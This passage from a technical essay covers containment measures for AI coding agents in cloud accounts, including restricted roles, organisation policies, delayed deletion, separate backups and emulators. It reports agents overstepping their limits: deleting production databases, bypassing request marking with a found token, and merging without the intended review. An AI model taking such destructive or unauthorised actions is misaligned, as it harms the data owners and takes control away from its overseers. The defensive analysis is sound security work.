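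The simplest measure is to give agents a separate account that contains no production systems. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit, which makes a coding agent, began automatically separating development and production databases after its agent deleted a customer's production data. Within an account, the agent can have its own role with read-only access by default, which AWS notes is enough for many analysis and reporting tasks. Read-only access prevents changes but not leaks, so the role should still not be able to read data that the task does not require.

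Developers may choose a role for their local agent that is too powerful. AWS offers two ways to limit the consequences. A permission boundary limits what a particular role can do. A service control policy limits whole accounts in an organisation, including the people who use them. AWS says both work regardless of the role the developer selects, but a permission boundary applies only to roles that have one. If the developer picks an old administrator role without a boundary, only the service control policy limits the agent.

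AWS gives an example of such a policy for one of its own services. It prevents anyone in a project from closing the account, and project members cannot change the policy.

Cloud providers can also apply different rules to agents and people. When an agent works through one of AWS's own MCP servers, AWS marks each request, and the caller cannot forge the mark. A company can then refuse some or all marked requests, and AWS provides an example policy that blocks them all. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes rules that block tools based on the agent's identity and the type of tool.

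But an agent with a shell can call AWS directly, and those requests aren't marked. A rule that forbids marked requests from deleting anything would not stop an agent that finds a token and sends its own request, as the agent at PocketOS did. Restricting the credential's permissions is safer because those limits apply however the agent sends the request.

Some destructive operations have to remain possible, but the provider can delay them so that people have time to notice and cancel. Railway already delayed some deletions before the PocketOS incident, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway broadened the policy afterwards. A delay is useful only if it covers every route to deletion, including the one programs use.

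Backups need to be stored in a different location from the live data and protected by a different credential, so that one request cannot delete both, as apparently happened at PocketOS. The cloud service can also require a second person to approve the most dangerous operations.

### Which limits survive a compromised laptop

An agent in a well-made sandbox has only the credentials its developer gives it. Malware on the laptop can use everything the developer can use. Suppose A is the set of actions that the agent's role permits, B is the permission boundary on that role, D is what the developer's own logins permit, and O is what the organisation's policy allows. Then:

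agent in its sandbox: A ∩ B ∩ O

compromised laptop: ((A ∩ B) ∪ D) ∩ O

The developer can normally do everything the agent can, so the second line reduces to D ∩ O. The agent's narrow role and its boundary no longer restrict the attacker, and only the organisation's policy still does. That policy can forbid actions that no developer needs to take from a laptop, such as deleting backups, but it cannot forbid the actions that the developer's daily work requires.

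The other limits divide in a similar way.

| Limit | Against a deceived agent in its sandbox | Against a fully compromised laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account for agents | Works | Works only if the laptop has no login for production |
| Read-only role for the agent | Prevents changes but not leaks | Fails if the laptop also has a broader role |
| Special rules for requests through agent servers | Works unless the agent can call the cloud directly | Fails, because the attacker can call the cloud directly |
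| Organisation-wide ban on an action | Works | Works unless the laptop can change the policy |
| Delayed deletion | Works if someone notices in time | Works if someone notices in time and the laptop cannot cancel the delay |
| Backups under a different credential | Works against deletion | Works against deletion if that credential is not on the laptop |
| Approval by a second person | Works if that person checks the request | Works if that person checks the request on another device |
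| Emulated cloud for tests | Works if the agent has no real credentials | Fails if the laptop has real credentials |

A separate "admin" profile for approvals is of little use if the developer is logged in to both it and their ordinary profile on the same laptop. The log shows two identities, but malware on the laptop can use both. Even a second person on another device can approve the wrong thing, as Bybit's signers did.

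Most of these limits protect data from destruction rather than theft. Attackers stole LastPass customers' vaults by copying the backups, which a deletion delay would not have prevented. A delay also doesn't stop someone from overwriting records one by one. The only firm protection in the table for data that would be harmful to leak is keeping production logins off the laptop, which is inconvenient for anyone who has to fix production systems in a hurry.

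Developers usually control remote agents from their laptops. Claude Code lets a developer send instructions to a running cloud session from any computer with the right login, so malware on the laptop could presumably send them too. The session's limits would still apply, so if it can only push to one branch and someone else has to merge the result, the attacker gains much less than by using the developer's own GitHub token.

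### An emulated cloud for tests

Agents often need to try things in the cloud before their code works. An emulator imitates the provider's services on a local or disposable machine, so the agent can create storage, run programs and delete everything without touching a real account. LocalStack, which sells an emulator for AWS, points out that a code sandbox does not protect the real account in this way, because sandboxed code with real AWS credentials still sends its requests to the real AWS.

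In LocalStack's demonstration, Claude Code built a small system that reads an uploaded file, counts its words and puts the result in a message queue. The agent had not given the program permission to write to the queue, so the emulator refused the request. The agent then found the missing permission, added it and ran the test again. On a real account, an agent might have fixed the error by granting far more access than the program needed.

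This worked because LocalStack had turned on permission checks for the demonstration. By default, the emulator records a violation but lets the request through, so a test can pass even though the same program would fail on AWS. A team that watches only for failures would not learn whether its permissions are right.

An emulator contains no production data, so it cannot help with a fault that occurs only in production. It also has to be the only cloud the agent can reach. An agent that has been told its cloud is imaginary has little reason to be careful with it, a risk the misconfigured cybersecurity exercises illustrate. If a wrong address or leftover credential connects the agent to the real account, it may delete things there that it would otherwise have asked about. It is better to give the agent credentials that only the emulator accepts.

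### Whether the agent should stay on the laptop

12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics* calls local coding agents "inherently unsafe". Its author admits to running Claude Code without permission requests after growing tired of approving them. *Agentics* argues that an agent can have only two of three qualities: power, easy setup and security. It calls sandboxes and lists of forbidden files "bandaids" because an agent has to read and write files to be useful. It proposes running the agent on a cloud machine with nothing valuable on it and keeping the keys in a proxy.

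The author's company sells such machines, but the complaint about permission requests is consistent with Anthropic's measurements. Calling local agents "inherently" unsafe goes too far, though. The author's design is a virtual machine without credentials, which a developer can also run on a laptop. Nagashima's KVM-Agent takes this approach and keeps most of the developer's credentials out of the virtual machine. The usual local agent is unsafe because of the access it inherits, and an agent on a distant server can have that access too.

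A post on domenic.me describes a setup in which agents run without approvals in a Linux virtual machine on a home desktop, and the author controls them from a laptop or phone. The virtual machine is supposed to be disposable, but it is logged in to GitHub with the author's own credentials. The author also lets the machines log in to each other over SSH, which can give agents in the virtual machine a way to fetch files from the laptop. This contradicts Nagashima's rule that only the laptop should open connections.

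The author concedes that the arrangement is not really safe, but finds that it works fine in practice. The worst incident mentioned is an agent merging a change into a project's main branch without waiting for the review the author had intended. Destroying the virtual machine would not have reversed the merge, because the change was already on GitHub.

There is a good case for running agents locally. Anthropic runs code for its chat product in temporary containers on its own servers. It says the possible damage there is minimal, but Claude can also do very little because it has no lasting workspace and none of the user's files. Cloud sessions of Claude Code normally start from the code on GitHub, so they lack commits the developer has not yet pushed. In July they also did not support AWS's browser-based login. If a project is hard to set up in OpenAI's cloud, OpenAI suggests running Codex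 locally, among other options.

Speed and cost are weaker reasons to keep an agent on the laptop than they may seem. A process sandbox on the laptop starts almost at once, while a virtual machine has to boot. But Ghosh's whole test run, including downloading an image and starting the machine, took 28.5 seconds, which is short compared with an hour-long task. Installing a large project's tools could take much longer. Anthropic does not charge separately for its cloud machines, although running several sessions at once uses up a plan's limits faster. Building a private service is more expensive, and *Agentics* estimates that it takes a month of work.

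Anthropic also argues that a developer can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin it to one version so that it does not change later. The operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the developer has approved it. This is an advantage of local tools, provided that somebody reads the code.

However, the argument is about where the tool runs, not where the agent runs. An agent on the laptop can call a remote tool that its operator changes overnight, and an agent on a disposable machine can use a pinned tool that comes with the repository. The pinned tool may be safer there, because an undiscovered flaw in it would expose only one project, while an MCP server on the laptop normally has the developer's full access.

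Superconductor's *Why coding agents belong in remote sandboxes* accepts that a local sandbox can be a good default for an individual's lightweight tasks. Its case is stronger for companies, which without remote sandboxes would have to trust every developer to configure a laptop correctly and keep it that way. A company can check one shared environment far more easily than 200 laptops. But a mistake in that environment affects everyone who uses it, so the company has to test it as carefully as it would once have tested a bastion host.
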